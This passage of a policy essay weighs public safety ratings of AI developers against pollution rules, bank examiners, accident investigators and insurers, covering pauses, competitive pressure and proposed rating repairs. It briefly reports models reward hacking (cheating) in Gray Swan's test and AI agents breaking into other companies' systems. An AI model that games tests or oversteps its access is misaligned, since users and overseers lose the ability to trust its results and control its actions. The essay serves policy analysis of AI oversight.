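The pollution studies are a fair precedent for most AI safeguards but a poor one for pauses. When a factory halves its emissions, the river gets cleaner whatever other factories do. Similarly, a developer that stops its agents from breaking into other companies' systems prevents those break-ins even if its competitors do nothing. But a pause may not prevent harm, because a competitor may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

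Delays are also expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so a delay that lost it 1% of a quarter's sales would cost about $170 million, or 170 times the maximum penalty for a first violation of Illinois's audit law. Anthropic warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)), and that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). According to Mowshowitz, it also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve itself. A rater who lowered its score for pursuing this would be asking it to give up what it sees as the core of its business.

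Foreign competitors make it harder for ratings to put pressure on AI developers. A low grade from an American non-profit may embarrass a company in San Francisco, where many recruits and journalists will read it. It probably matters less to a company in Hangzhou, and a customer who only wants the cheapest capable model can buy from either company.

Competition can favour safety, though. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, while open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. A model that doesn't cheat is a better product, so a developer in any country can gain customers by improving on that measure. A public rating should work best for safeguards that also improve the product.

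### What better design could repair

Confidential access would let raters check evidence that is too dangerous to publish, but readers would have to trust the raters' judgement, and developers would still decide whom to admit and on what terms. As with blank answers, raters would have to score a refusal at least as low as a bad finding, or developers could score better by refusing. Even then, a rater would probably get full access at only a few companies, since four of the nine didn't answer the institute's survey.

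**Updating grades at each release** would remove much of the delay. Suppose each of the nine companies releases six major models a year, and seven reviewers spend a day on each model. That would take 378 reviewer-days a year, compared with 126 for two editions. The institute could save time by updating only the evidence that depends on the model and reviewing governance once or twice a year. Updating at release would still miss dangers that arise earlier, whether in testing, where the attack on Hugging Face began, or in use by the developer's own staff.

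**Incident records** would give raters feedback on common failures. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI. The law won't help raters much as it stands, because the state will publish only anonymised totals, which raters can't use to grade a particular company. Legislators would need to require the release of at least the company's name and the type of incident once any security flaw is fixed.

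**Minimum thresholds** would limit how far strong domains offset weak ones. They would also give customers and governments a simple rule, such as buying only from developers with at least a C in every domain. On the latest grades, that rule would exclude all nine developers, since none got more than a D+ for existential safety, so a customer who needs a model would ignore it. Thresholds also make small errors matter more. The institute's report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its tables and a C+ in its text, which would decide whether OpenAI passed a C+ threshold.

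All four repairs together would give raters fresher and more complete evidence about ordinary failures. Raters still couldn't calibrate their opinions on catastrophes, force a developer to open its files or make its competitors wait. Bank supervisors, accident investigators and insurers each have an advantage that public raters lack.

### Bank examiners, accident investigators and insurers

American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners can demand records and question staff, and their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Examiners also score each bank from 1 to 5 but keep the score secret, partly because a bad one could cause a run on the bank. A public rating gives the rater no right to enter a company or give it orders. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic have some of an examiner's access, but only because the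 companies invited them. Even legal power doesn't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

After an air crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence, determine the cause and recommend changes that would benefit every airline. It aims to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and the law bars people from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. The board can't impose its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives. Unlike a grade, which shows only that a developer did badly, an investigation explains what went wrong and who should fix it. The duty to respond would be especially useful in AI, where researchers found no specific public response to most of the serious problems that outside evaluators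 had reported. This approach depends on having accidents to learn from, so it would do little to prevent a first catastrophe.

Insurers inspect what they insure and lose money if they misjudge it, so they have a financial reason to be accurate that a donor-funded rater doesn't have. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to check boilers and could refuse to cover unsafe ones. Insurers can also reward careful companies with lower premiums. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. Suppose an accident has a 0.1% yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review). An insurer would therefore have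 good reason to inspect for data breaches and faulty agents, but little financial reason to look for risks of much greater harm.
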